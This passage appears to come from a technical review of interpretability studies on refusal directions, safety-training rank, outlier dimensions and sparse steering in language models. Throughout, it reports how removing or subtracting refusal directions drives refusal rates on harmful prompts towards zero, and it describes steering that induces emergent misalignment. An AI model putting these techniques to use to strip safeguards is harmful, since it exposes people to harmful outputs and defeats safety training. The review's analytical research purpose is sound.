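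Joad and colleagues describe this as one control with many styles, but their removal results fit that description less well. In Gemma, removing any one of the directions for hate speech, help with crimes or inappropriate topics cut the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 50% to zero. Removing any one of the directions for incomplete, indeterminate, unsupported or humanizing requests left the rate at 34% to 45%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was between 35% and 64% whichever direction they removed. Pushing a model hard enough in any of many directions will produce a refusal, but that doesn't show that the model's own refusals all depend on the same direction.

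Joad and colleagues explain the overlap with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a learned set of thousands. For each kind of refusal, they listed the 1,000 features that best separated refused prompts from answered ones. Gemma has 16,384 features per layer, and between 421 and 591 of them, depending on the layer, appeared in all eleven lists. On this account, the directions share a core of common features and differ in many specialised ones.

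A suitable steering vector can remove one kind of refusal and keep another. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, computed a vector for Qwen3-Next-80B from politically sensitive prompts, many of them about China. Steering with it removed almost all political refusals, but the model still refused the harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a standard safety test. So the claim that refusal has one direction is at best true of one kind of refusal, and even there the cones suggest that r is one of several possible directions.

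### The effective rank of safety training

Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, made a before-and-after comparison on the public versions of three chat models and showed how easily such a comparison goes wrong. The method runs the base model and its safety-trained version on the same 200 harmful prompts and subtracts one model's activations from the other's at the last token. This gives 200 difference vectors. A singular value decomposition then finds perpendicular directions that account for the differences and orders them by strength, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … . The effective rank is the smallest k for which

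σ₁² + … + σₖ² ≥ 0.95 × (sum of all σ²)

The error comes from formatting. A chat model normally receives each prompt inside a chat template, with markers for the user's turn and the model's turn, while a base model receives plain text. The difference between their activations therefore reflects both safety training and formatting. Nakamura corrects for this by giving both models the same template.

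| Model | Width | Different formats | Same template | Same template, average difference removed | Same template, average shift on harmless prompts subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 46 | 12.0 | 77.6 | 41 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3,584 | 34 | 17.4 | 76.2 | 43 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3,584 | 34 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 59 |

All of these are effective ranks averaged over layers. The whole numbers are the shares Nakamura reports multiplied by the model's width. Formatting alone had inflated the rank by a factor of two to four.

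Much of the apparent concentration of safety training in the corrected figures of 12 to 17 has nothing to do with harm. The chat model differs from the base model by a large shift that is common to all prompts, harmful and harmless. This shift accounts for most of the total, so a few more directions are enough to reach 95%. At a threshold of 80%, the effective rank in the middle layers of Llama and Gemma falls to one. Removing the average difference first raises the rank to between 76 and 80. Even that may be too low, because 200 prompts can't reveal more than 200 directions. Nakamura checked that the rank was levelling off as the number of prompts grew, but only with the average difference left in.

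The common shift also hides the refusal direction. With matching templates, the strongest direction had a cosine similarity with r of only 0.18 to 0.39. Nakamura then subtracted the average shift on harmless prompts, leaving the changes from safety training that were specific to harmful prompts. This raised the similarity to 0.77 in Llama, 0.86 in Gemma and 0.50 in Qwen. The effective rank of this remainder is 41 to 59, which is arguably a better estimate than 12 to 17 of how many directions safety training uses.

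Nakamura next tested whether refusal depends on the directions from the template-matched comparison. Removing the top three from the middle layers cut refusals of 100 new harmful prompts from 99% to zero in Gemma and from 96% to 54% in Qwen, but only from 97% to 80% in Llama. Removing three random directions left refusals at 94% to 99%. Removing a single direction was enough to make refusals collapse in Gemma. Removing ten cut refusals to 6% in Qwen, and removing 20 cut them to 10% in Llama.

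In Llama, refusals were at 80% with three directions removed but back up to 92% with five. Removing only the second-strongest direction had almost no effect. Training can move activations a long way along a direction that refusal doesn't depend on.

As in the abstention study, random directions are a weak control for outliers, because three of them together cover only about 0.07% of any single coordinate in a model 4,096 wide. Nakamura also scored refusals by searching for 15 keywords, which would count garbled text as compliance. The keyword scores matched a language model's in every case, but this was checked only for Llama.

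Contrasts unrelated to safety also have low effective rank. Nakamura repeated the measurement in Llama and Gemma with contrasts between English and French and between questions and statements, and found effective ranks of about 31 to 37. The values for safety, 12 and 17.4, are two to three times lower, but all of these ranks are less than 1.1% of the number of available directions. Outliers might be part of the reason. Effective rank weights directions by squared size, so a few dimensions with very large variation could keep it low for almost any contrast. Rescaling every dimension to the same variance before computing effective rank would test this.

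A higher rank also does not make a safety behaviour harder to remove. Nakamura trained small networks, 128 units wide, to follow a simple safety rule, and pushed some to spread the rule over more directions. Two versions reached the same effective rank, about 40% of the width. One still followed the rule every time after Nakamura deleted 80 directions, while the other followed it only 10% of the time after 40 were deleted.

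### Measuring the spread over dimensions

Rotating the whole residual stream doesn't change ranks, cones or cosine similarities, so testing whether a refusal direction favours particular dimensions requires measures that depend on the axes.

One such measure is k95, the smallest share of dimensions that together hold 95% of a vector's squared length. To find it, sort the entries by size, square them, and add them up from the largest until the total reaches 95%. Another is the participation ratio:

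PR = (Σ rᵢ²)² / Σ rᵢ⁴

The participation ratio of a vector with d entries is 1 if only one entry is nonzero and d if all entries are equal in magnitude, so it serves as an effective number of dimensions. When the entries average about zero, it is also roughly d divided by their kurtosis, the measure of heavy tails that Kaul and colleagues used on activations.

The two measures can give very different results because the participation ratio depends mostly on the largest entries, while k95 depends mostly on how many small entries it takes to reach the threshold. For the vector (3, 1, 1, 1), whose squared entries are 9, 1, 1 and 1, the participation ratio is 144/84, or about 1.7, because one entry is much larger than the rest. But the three largest entries hold only 11/12 of the squared total, or 92%, so all four are needed to reach 95% and k95 is 100%.

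Neither number means much without a random baseline. To draw a random direction, take each entry from a normal distribution and rescale the vector to length one. Let φ be the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. The share of entries with a magnitude above t is

2(1 − Φ(t))

and the share of squared length that those entries hold is

2 ∫ z² φ(z) dz, from t to infinity

Because the derivative of φ(z) is −zφ(z), integrating by parts turns this into

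2(t·φ(t) + 1 − Φ(t))

If the entries of a random direction are normally distributed, the 55.3% with absolute values above about 0.59 standard deviations hold 95% of the squared length, so its k95 is 55.3%. The largest 44.5% hold 90%, and the largest 12.4% hold half. Squaring gives large entries more weight, so the squared length looks concentrated even though all the entries come from the same distribution.

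A random direction with d standard normal entries has a participation ratio (PR) of about d²/(3d) = d/3, because z² averages 1 and z⁴ averages 3 for a standard normal entry z. For 2,304 dimensions, the PR is about 768.

### Refusal directions against the random baseline

Siu and colleagues found that the entries of the refusal direction in four models had a roughly bell-shaped distribution centred near zero, with heavy tails. They flagged an entry as an outlier if it lay more than 2.5 interquartile ranges beyond the middle half of the values. For a normal distribution, this threshold is about four standard deviations from zero, and a random direction in these models would usually have no entry that far out.

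| Direction | Dimensions holding 90% | Dimensions holding 95% | Outlying entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.5% | 55.3% | Usually none |
| Phi-4-Mini | 43.4% | 54.3% | 1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 43.4% | 54.3% | At least 2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.8% | 53.1% | 8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.1% | 50.9% | 1 |

The comparison with a random direction is this reference's own calculation. Siu and colleagues report the 95% figures, and the 90% figures follow from the number of leftover dimensions in one of their steering tests. They argue that an arbitrary direction would not be this sparse, but the largest gap in k95 is only about four percentage points. That gap is probably not due to chance, because k95 for a random direction in 2,304 dimensions would typically vary by about 0.7 points.

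k95 is a poor way to look for outliers. Suppose that one entry of a 2,304-dimensional direction held a quarter of its squared length and all the others were normally distributed. Then 51% of the dimensions would hold 95% of the squared length and 39% would hold 90%, which is very close to the figures for Gemma 2 2B. The participation ratio, by contrast, would fall from 768 to 16. So Gemma's k95 could come from a nearly random direction or from one with a quarter of its squared length in a single dimension.

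The match doesn't show that Gemma has such an entry, because slightly heavy tails across hundreds of dimensions could produce the same k95. But Siu and colleagues describe Gemma's one outlying entry as large, so the single-entry explanation is worth checking. The participation ratio should be easy to compute with their released code and raw results.

Siu and colleagues also don't check whether the outlying entries of r fall on the model's outlier dimensions, and even a match could be sampling noise. Recomputing r from a different set of prompts would help rule out noise, because only a real difference should keep its sign and approximate size.

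García-Ferrero and colleagues also concluded that refusal is spread over many dimensions, but their method would hide outliers if there were any. Their vector is not a plain difference of averages, Δ. They multiply Δ by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix Σ plus a small constant λ:

v = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δ

If the dimensions vary independently, this divides each entry of Δ by that dimension's variance plus λ. With λ = 1, an outlier dimension with a difference of 10 and a standard deviation of 80 gets an entry of 10/6,401, or about 0.002. An ordinary dimension with a difference of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 gets 0.25. The outlier's entry is about 160 times smaller, even though its difference was 20 times larger. This makes sense for steering, where the aim is to ignore unreliable dimensions, but the result can't be compared with figures for r itself.

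We also can't tell from the spread of r how many of its entries are responsible for its effect. Later layers may respond strongly to some dimensions and not at all to others. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.2 3B, keeping just 9 of the refusal vector's 3,072 entries lowered steering success by only about 5%.

### Deception, sycophancy, emergent misalignment and personas

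Refusal is the most studied safety behaviour, but researchers have found directions for others. Wollschläger and colleagues cite 2023 work by Zou and colleagues on directions for honesty and truthfulness, which are the closest counterparts to a deception direction. Joad and colleagues cite similar work on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

The evidence on rank is more detailed for emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples becomes harmful in unrelated areas. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code, averaged the changes in its activations, and added this average to the original model's activations at layers 22 to 25. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, the original model gave no coherent harmful answers, while the steered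 model gave them to 23% of requests and the fine-tuned model to 20%. Vectors from fine-tuning on secure code did not have a comparable effect.

Cao and colleagues also projected the vector onto smaller subspaces. The share of harmful answers rose quickly over the first few directions and levelled off at ten, so they concluded that the harmful part of the vector is low-rank. Nakamura's English and French controls are a reason for caution here too, since a similar test on a harmless change in behaviour might level off just as early.

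Researchers commonly find directions for personas, such as an apathetic or overly human-like assistant, with the persona vector method (Chen et al., 2025). A language model writes pairs of prompts that encourage or discourage a trait, and the vector is the average difference between the activations they produce. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu et al., 2026) applied this method to 20 traits, using 5 prompt pairs and 100 questions for each. The direction was much the same across questions for some traits, but for others it varied so much that the average matched individual questions poorly. Traits with less consistent directions tended to be harder to steer, with a correlation of −0.46 between inconsistency and the best steering result. Most of the 20 traits were matters of style, such as framing every answer in terms of cooking, so the results may not carry over to harmful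 personas.

How widely these directions are spread over dimensions appears to be an open question. Cao and colleagues and Robertson and colleagues analyse their vectors through ranks, cosine similarities and steering scores, which don't measure the contribution of individual dimensions. Computing a participation ratio for each vector would take little extra work, but the emergent misalignment vector would need some care because Cao and colleagues average over every token in the prompt, including the first. If fine-tuning changed a massive activation at the first token by even 1%, the vector could have a clear outlier entry unrelated to misalignment.

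## Steering experiments restricted to a few dimensions

Researchers can test which entries of a refusal direction produce its effect by deleting some and steering with the rest. Three studies did this in 2026, and all three found that part of the vector works about as well as the whole. One kept the vector's largest entries, another kept the entries to which later layers respond most strongly, and the third kept the dimensions where the model's activations are largest, making it the only one to select for outlier dimensions.

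### Keeping the largest entries

Siu and colleagues kept the largest entries of each model's refusal direction, up to a chosen share of its squared length, and ignored the others when measuring how far an activation points along the direction. Let m be a list with a one for every kept dimension and a zero for the rest, and let ⊙ stand for multiplying entry by entry. Steering then replaces an activation x by

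x′ = x − ((m ⊙ x) · r̂) r̂

Siu and colleagues tested this on 512 harmful prompts, using a classifier to judge whether each answer was harmful. At the 95% cut, which keeps just over half of the dimensions, steering retained 97% to 102% of the full direction's success. The paper's headline figure of 86% to 99% is lower because it also restricts steering to certain attention and MLP blocks. Siu and colleagues suggest that the reduced direction can outperform the full one because the small entries only add noise. But sampling error on 512 prompts is about 1.6 percentage points, so the excess over 100% may be due to chance.

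They conclude that refusal occupies a small number of nearly axis-aligned dimensions, and they support this with two controls in which steering mostly failed. In one, they steered with only the smallest entries of the refusal direction. In the other, they rotated the direction at random and then steered with the same number of its largest entries.

| Model | Dimensions kept | Success with largest entries | Success with the other entries | Success with rotated direction |
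|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 50.9% | 101.5% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.1% | 99.0% | 14.3% | 10.8% |
| Phi-4-Mini | 54.3% | 100.6% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 54.3% | 96.8% | 12.3% | 11.2% |

All success figures are percentages of what the full direction achieves. Qwen and Mistral score above 10% in both controls, possibly because they answer some harmful prompts without steering.

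### Why the controls do not show axis alignment

The following argument is this reference's own, checked against the paper's appendices. In a random direction, the largest 55% of dimensions hold 95% of the squared length, nearly the same share as in the refusal directions. Deleting the other 45% leaves a vector whose cosine similarity with the original is √0.95, or about 0.97. Steering with this vector should therefore have almost the same effect as steering with the original, whether or not the original favours particular axes.

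The control with the smallest entries is unfair, even though it uses about as many dimensions, because these are the entries left over after the cut and hold only 5% of the squared length (10% in a second version with a lower cut). Suppose harmful prompts lie 10 units further along r̂ than harmless ones. The full direction removes all 10, the largest entries remove 9.5, and the smallest remove 0.5 or 1. We would expect steering this weak to fail whichever dimensions it used.

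The paper's other results also look like an effect of steering strength. With about 10% of dimensions, which hold half of the direction's squared length, steering is at most about half as successful. Steering along the full direction at 50%, 10% and 5% strength would be a useful extra control. If success fell in the same way, the choice of dimensions would have made no difference.

The rotation control has a different problem. Siu and colleagues rotated the refusal direction but not the activations. A randomly rotated direction is a random direction, nearly at right angles to the original, so steering along it should fail even without a mask, as steering along random directions did in Nakamura's experiments. The paper doesn't report the result for the rotated direction without a mask, which would have shown this.

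A proper control would rotate both the direction and the activations, and only then apply the mask:

1. Draw a random rotation Q and compute Qr̂ and Qx.
2. Check that steering without a mask still works. It must, because Qx · Qr̂ = x · r̂.
3. Keep the same number of entries as before, this time the largest entries of Qr̂.
4. Steer with the masked measurement and return to the original coordinates:

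x′ = x − ((m ⊙ Qx) · Qr̂) r̂

If refusal were axis-aligned, its signal would be concentrated in the original coordinates and spread out in the rotated ones, so the mask would do much worse after rotation. But the formula for a random direction predicts little difference. With the same number of dimensions as in the table, a rotated direction would keep 93.3% of its squared length in Gemma, 94.2% in Qwen and 94.6% in Phi and Mistral, compared with 95% in the original coordinates.

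The control would be more informative with far fewer dimensions. The largest 1% of a random direction's entries account for about 8% of its squared length. If the largest 1% of a refusal direction's entries accounted for 40%, and steering with only those entries worked much better than steering with only the largest 1% after rotation, that would be good evidence of axis alignment.

There is also some doubt about what the mask did. The formula above, from the main text, applies the mask when reading the activation but changes every coordinate. An appendix describes the method used throughout the paper as the reverse, which reads every coordinate but changes only the selected ones:

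x′ = x − (x · r̂)(m ⊙ r̂)

For example, if x = (8, 6), r̂ = (0.8, 0.6) and the mask keeps only the first dimension, masking the reading gives (2.88, 2.16), so both coordinates shrink. Masking the writing gives (0, 6), so only the first coordinate changes. Both results have a component of 3.6 along r̂, down from 10, so they may well have the same effect on refusals. But only masked writing tests whether changing the selected dimensions is enough, because masked reading also changes the other dimensions.

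### Which blocks write the refusal direction

Siu and colleagues also asked which parts of the model build the refusal direction. To find out, they removed r̂ from the output of only some attention and MLP blocks. They started with all the blocks before a chosen layer, then dropped blocks from this set one at a time as long as steering still worked nearly as well. Steering only the remaining 28% to 48% of blocks was 88% to 101% as successful as steering the whole stream.

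The complement test is informative here, unlike the dimension controls, because more blocks were left out than kept. Steering only the blocks left out achieved 2% of full success in Gemma, 3% in Phi, 18% in Mistral and 35% in Qwen. In Qwen, at least, a fair amount of the signal comes from outside the selected blocks. The selected blocks also account for only 50% to 63% of the refusal direction, so steering doesn't have to remove all of it. Attention blocks made the largest single contributions in all four models, while the MLP contributions were smaller and more spread out. Two MLP blocks in Qwen wrote against the direction.

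Restricting the intervention also did less damage. Removing r̂ from every earlier block in Phi-4-Mini lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 22.4 points and its score on grade-school mathematics by 28.1 points. Using only the selected blocks and applying the mask reduced these losses to 2.0 and 1.4 points. The mask keeps the largest entries, so it wouldn't have removed an outlier from the direction, and most of the improvement probably comes from intervening on fewer blocks. In the other three models, even the full intervention lowered scores by less than two points on either test.

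Siu and colleagues found that the largest outputs of these blocks fell on different dimensions of the stream from block to block, and were not concentrated where r has its largest entries. This counts somewhat against a shared refusal dimension, because if refusal were stored in a few dimensions, all the blocks should write strongly to them. But Siu and colleagues plotted each block's average output on harmful prompts, not the difference between harmful and harmless ones, so whatever a block writes on every prompt could hide a smaller signal about harm.

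### Choosing dimensions by their effect on the output

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha selected dimensions by their effect on the output rather than by the size of their entries in the steering vector, because even large entries may have little effect on later layers. They increased the steering strength in small steps. At each step, they measured the gradient, which is how much a small change in each activation entry would shift the next word from the one the unsteered model would produce towards the one the steered model would produce. They then deleted the steering vector's entries in dimensions with small average gradients.

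Cheng and colleagues tested steering vectors on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, subtracting a vector to suppress refusals and adding it to cause them. Besides the usual vector, which is a difference of averages, they trained two others for Gemma and Llama. Across the vectors, performance held up until they had deleted about 85% of a vector's entries in Gemma, 96% in Llama and 88% in Qwen.

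The next table gives steering success for the difference of averages on StrongREJECT, the set of harmful requests also used in the emergent misalignment experiment. Each row compares three ways of choosing the same number of dimensions.

| Model | Dimensions kept | Largest gradients | Largest entries | Random | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16% | 83% | 74% | 8% | 85% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4% | 83% | 76% | 28% | 87% |
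| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.3% | 83% | 11% | 13% | 87% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12% | 86% | 86% | 56% | 89% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.1% | 43% | 44% | 4% | 89% |

The Llama row with 0.3% of dimensions is the nine-entry vector mentioned earlier. Keeping the nine largest entries instead gives only 11%. On JailbreakBench, a smaller set of harmful requests, the drop was larger, from 85% to 76%.

However, the nine-entry vector can switch off refusal in Llama but not induce it. Adding the full vector made Llama refuse 97% of harmless requests, while adding the nine-entry version made it refuse only 4.5%. A vector restricted to 4% of the dimensions, about 117 well-chosen entries, still worked in both directions.

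We would expect this one-way effect if refusal needed these nine dimensions to function but they carried no information about harm, because disturbing them would then break refusals without creating any. A simpler explanation is that harmless requests may start further from the point where the model refuses, so causing a refusal takes stronger steering than preventing one. Deleting entries at random produces the same imbalance. With only a random 16% of its entries kept, the Llama vector still suppressed refusals on 67% of StrongREJECT prompts but caused them on only 22% of harmless ones.

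### Why random deletion also does little harm

Cheng and colleagues found that deleting about 40% of the entries at random hardly affected steering. At first this seems to conflict with the finding that a few dimensions matter most, because random deletion should often remove some of those dimensions.

Some geometry helps. Suppose we keep each entry of a vector s with probability p. The dot product of the shortened vector with s is the sum of the kept squares, which is about p‖s‖². The shortened vector's length is about √p‖s‖. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives

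cosine similarity ≈ p‖s‖² / (√p‖s‖ × ‖s‖) = √p

After a random 40% deletion, the shortened vector's cosine similarity to s is √0.6, or about 0.77, and its push along s is 60% as strong. Its other component is random and at right angles to s, so it usually has little effect on refusal. Random deletion is therefore roughly the same as steering at lower strength, and it reduces the steering effect little as long as the original push was stronger than necessary.

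This fits with the gradient results because a steering effect can be redundant and still be spread unevenly across dimensions. Suppose a steering vector has 100 entries and must have a total effect of 35 to switch off a refusal. Ten of the entries contribute 4 each, and the other ninety contribute two-thirds each, for a total of 100. A random 60 entries contribute about 60 and the ten strongest contribute 40, so either set is enough. A random ten contribute only about 10, which is too little.

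The same geometry can help test whether large entries have a special role. If they matter only because they add more push, success should depend on the total push and not on how the researcher chose the dimensions. The next table applies this test to Gemma 2 2B. The success rates come from Cheng and colleagues, and the push was calculated for this report, assuming normally distributed entries.

| Dimensions kept | Share of the original push | Steering success |
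|---|---|---|
| Largest 47% | 91% | 84% |
| Random 67% | 67% | 84% |
| Largest 16% | 58% | 74% |
| Random 47% | 47% | 60% |
| Largest 5% | 28% | 29% |
| Random 16% | 16% | 8% |
| Largest 2% | 15% | 9% |
| Random 5% | 5% | 13% |

Success falls steadily as the push gets smaller, whichever rule selected the dimensions, except in the last row, which rests on a single random draw. The largest entries seem to work better than random ones only because they make up more of the vector. This supports the objection to Siu and colleagues' reading, and the evidence comes from one of the models they studied, though at a different layer.

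Selecting dimensions by gradient doesn't fit this pattern. In Gemma, the 16% of dimensions with the largest gradients give 83% success, ten times the rate for a random 16%. Later layers evidently respond much more strongly to some dimensions than to others, which is better evidence that individual coordinates matter than any measure of how r is spread.

Gemma's k95 of 51% leaves open whether one entry holds a quarter of the vector's squared length. If one did, and later layers responded to it normally, the largest 0.8% of entries would provide about 30% of the push and should give a success rate near 30%. Those entries gave a success rate of 4%, so either the vector has no dominant entry or that entry has little effect on refusal.

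In Qwen 3 8B, by contrast, the largest 0.1% of entries, about four dimensions out of 4,096, gave 44% success, half as much as the full vector. Four entries of a normally distributed vector would provide only about 1% of the push. This is probably the strongest hint in these experiments that a refusal direction can depend on a few coordinates. The four may be outlier dimensions, which tend to get large entries in r even from sampling noise. But they caused refusals on only 2.5% of harmless requests, so they may disturb refusal without representing harm.

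### Were the sparse vectors shorter, and are their dimensions outliers?

Deleting entries from a vector shortens it unless the researcher scales it back up. Cheng and colleagues don't mention rescaling. If they didn't rescale, nine entries of average size would have about 5% of the full Llama vector's length, which would make their effect on refusals even more surprising.

The perplexity results leave some doubt about whether the sparse vectors were scaled up. On ordinary web text and other documents, Llama's perplexity was 12.0 without steering, 15.8 with the full vector and 20.9 with the nine-entry version. A much shorter vector would usually do less damage than the full one. Perhaps the deleted entries had been offsetting some of the damage, or perhaps the sparse vectors were scaled up after all. The order of the rows in the Gemma table is the same either way, because scaling each vector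 back to its original length would only replace each share of the push by its square root.

Higher perplexity also suggests that the selected dimensions are not specific to refusal. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a dimension during refusal steering, so a dimension that affects nearly every behaviour will also score highly. Repeating the selection for an unrelated behaviour, such as answering in French, would show how many of the same dimensions are selected again.

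Cheng and colleagues report that their three vectors shared more surviving dimensions than chance would predict, although the cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42. But the gradients come from the same layer of the same model, so much of this overlap could reflect dimensions the model is sensitive to in general.

The researchers did not compare the surviving dimensions with the model's outlier dimensions. Gradient selection isn't designed to favour outliers, because a dimension with any given gradient can have a usual value of 0.2 or 2,000. The comparison would only require listing the surviving dimensions and the dimensions with unusually large or variable activations, for the same layer and tokens.

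Cheng and colleagues also found that steering works mainly by changing the information that attention heads pass along, and hardly at all by changing which tokens they attend to. When they fixed the attention weights at their unsteered values while steering, performance fell by only 9% on average. When they instead fixed the information that the heads pass along, it fell by 64%. This largely rules out one way in which outliers might matter. Massive activations help to create attention sinks, so a steering vector might have worked by disturbing a massive activation and thereby changing where attention goes.

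### Choosing dimensions by activation size

Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) come closest to testing outlier dimensions, because in *Embracing Anisotropy* they selected dimensions by the size of the model's activations. They argue that dimensions with extreme values have specific roles in the model and are not just by-products of training. To rank the dimensions, they averaged each one's activation over the tokens of a prompt, took the magnitude, and averaged the results over prompts and layers.

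For the refusal experiment, the researchers ranked dimensions using 260 harmful requests followed by compliant answers. Their steering vector was the average difference between activations on compliant and refusing phrases placed after harmful requests, whereas the usual refusal direction is computed by comparing harmful with harmless prompts. They then added either the whole vector or only its entries in the highest-ranked dimensions. A language model judged the answers to 50 new requests.

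The restricted vector, which used 13% of dimensions according to the main text, reached a steering success of 92%. The full vector reached 84%, and vectors restricted to random dimensions stayed below 60%. Roh and colleagues conclude that a sparse set of critical dimensions mediates refusal.

The advantage over the full vector is weak evidence of a real difference, since 92% and 84% of 50 prompts are 46 and 42 successes. Even if the two methods had disagreed only on the four prompts that make up this gap, an exact test would give a p-value of 0.125.

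The restricted method also had more chances to do well. Roh and colleagues reported its best result across five numbers of dimensions, from 100 to 500, each at a range of strengths, while the full vector could vary only in strength. With 100 dimensions, the restricted method peaked at 84%, the same as the full vector. This flexibility increased the improvement in their separate experiment on multiple-choice questions. Choosing the best number of dimensions for each of 57 subjects improved results by an average of 3.1 points, compared with 1.5 for the full vector. With the same number for every subject, the improvement was between 1.5 and 2.1 points.

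Differences in steering strength and text quality also complicate the comparison. Deleting entries shortens the vector, so at the same nominal strength the restricted version changes the activations less, and its strength can be raised further before the text becomes incoherent. Text quality fell for every method as strength increased. The paper reports only that the restricted method's quality was above 2 on a scale of 1 to 5 at the highest success rates. It also reports that the restricted method had higher success at equal text quality, which is a fairer comparison and perhaps the better argument for the method.

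The random control has the same weakness as Siu and colleagues' low-magnitude control. A random 13% of entries provides about 13% of the full vector's push, so it would need nearly eight times the strength to match the full vector. Dimensions with large activations usually vary more, so they probably have larger entries in the steering vector and provide much more than 13%. All the methods used the same range of strengths, so the random vectors may have been too weak. A better control would choose ordinary dimensions that together hold the same share of the vector's squared length as the large-activation dimensions.

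The details of the 92% result are also unclear. The paper doesn't name the model used for the refusal test. If the model was Gemma 2 2B, which the paper uses for most of its analysis, 13% would be 300 of 2,304 dimensions. But an appendix reports that success peaked at 92% with 500 dimensions, which would be 22%.

Either number is much larger than the number of outliers. Roh and colleagues list activation sizes in Gemma for biology questions:

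| Rank of dimension | Average magnitude |
|---|---|
| 1 | 115 |
| 5 | 17 |
| 10 | 11 |
| 50 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 1.9 |
| 300 | 1.35 |
| 500 | 1.19 |
| Average of all dimensions | 1.17 |

The ranking on harmful requests could differ, but its overall shape would probably be similar. If it is, at most a few dozen of the selected dimensions are outliers in any ordinary sense, and hundreds are close to average. Steering with only the top ten, and then with the other 290 of the top 300, would show which group is responsible for the effect. The smallest set in the paper has 100 dimensions, so the paper does not test the top ten alone.

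The ranking may have little to do with harmful requests. Of the ten highest-ranked dimensions for biology questions, eight are also among the top ten for mathematics. One of them has an average activation of 932 on the marker that starts every prompt, but no more than about 15 on any other token. It therefore ranks highly because of a massive activation that is the same for all prompts. A simple check would be to rank dimensions on harmless requests and steer with those instead. If this worked just as well, the selected dimensions would be generally influential and not specific to safety.

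### Comparing the three studies

| | Siu and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues | Roh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for keeping a dimension | Large entry in the refusal direction | Strong effect on the output | Large activation |
| Models | Four, up to 24 billion parameters | Three, up to 8 billion | One, not named |
| Intervention | Removes the direction | Adds or subtracts the vector | Adds the vector |
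| Dimensions kept | 51% to 54% | 4% to 16% | 13% or 22% |
| Success relative to the full vector | 97% to 102% | 95% to 98% | 110% |
| Same number of random dimensions | Not tested | 9% to 63% | Below 71% |

The percentages in the last two rows are relative to each study's own full vector, because the studies used different prompts and judges. For Cheng and colleagues, the percentages refer to the difference of averages on StrongREJECT.

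Siu and colleagues' number of dimensions depends mostly on the 95% cutoff, and Roh and colleagues' depends on which of five sizes did best on 50 prompts, so the numbers are not competing estimates of how many dimensions refusal uses. The gradient results are stronger evidence because Cheng and colleagues compared several selection rules at the same number of dimensions, on larger test sets and in three models. These results show that some coordinates have far more influence than others on whether steering works.

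None of the studies measured how many of the dimensions it selected are outliers by the usual definitions. Gemma 2 2B would be a good model for testing this, since Siu et al. and Cheng et al. computed refusal directions for it and Roh et al. published its activation sizes.

### Why successful steering does not locate refusal

Even if a steering vector worked with outlier dimensions alone, refusal might not normally depend on them. Steering shows that a change to the activations is sufficient to alter the outcome, but that change may never occur when the model runs without steering.

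Suppose a later layer computes a refusal score of 3a + b from two dimensions, and the model refuses when the score is above 10. Dimension a is always 2. Dimension b is 1 for harmless requests and 6 for harmful ones, so the scores are 7 and 12. Lowering a by 1 reduces the harmful score to 9 and stops the refusal, while b would have to fall by at least 2 to do the same. A researcher looking for the dimension where the smallest change stops the refusal would therefore choose a, even though only b carries information about harm.

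*Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) describes a method that controls refusals without using the refusal direction and moves activations to a point far from it. An intervention can therefore succeed without using the model's usual mechanism.

The sparse vectors also don't show that their dimensions are necessary. Cheng and colleagues deleted a random 84% of the Llama vector's entries, which would leave only one or two of the nine influential ones on average, and steering still succeeded on 67% of prompts. A direct test would delete those nine and keep the other 3,063.

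A researcher could find out where the model itself represents harm by swapping values between prompts instead of adding a vector. In the example, giving the harmful request the harmless request's value of a changes nothing, because both requests have the same value. Giving it the harmless request's value of b lowers the score to 7, and the model no longer refuses. None of the three studies swapped individual dimensions between harmful and harmless prompts. Swapping the outlier dimensions, and then equally large sets of ordinary ones, would use only values that the model produces naturally, so a change in refusals would be much harder to dismiss as an effect of unnatural values.

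## What happens when outlier dimensions are removed or read

Steering experiments change a refusal direction and leave most outliers roughly unchanged. Other researchers have deleted the outliers themselves, fixed them at their average, or tried to read a text's topic from them. These experiments measured general ability, not refusal, but they narrow down what an outlier could be doing when a model refuses.

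### Setting massive activations to zero or to their average

Sun, Chen and colleagues set massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appear, then let the rest of the model run as usual. In LLaMA2-7B, this changed at most four numbers, but perplexity rose to infinity and average accuracy on five sets of questions fell from 69% to 37%, about what guessing would give. Setting the same number of median-sized values to zero had no effect.

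They then replaced each massive activation with its average over 100 texts. Perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 5.47, and accuracy fell from 68.95% to 68.94%.

Setting the massive activations in this model to the same value for every text did almost no damage, so later layers don't rely on them to distinguish one text from another. The activations work like a bias, a constant that a layer adds regardless of its input, and a constant carries no information about whether a request is harmful.

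Predicting ordinary text and answering general questions might not trigger refusals, so a small harm signal could have gone unnoticed. LLaMA2-7B-Chat has massive activations on the same kinds of tokens as the base model. Repeating the replacement in the chat model and counting refusals would test for such a signal in that one model.

Owen and colleagues repeated both interventions on more models and found that the damage from zeroing varies enormously. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text.

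| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 |
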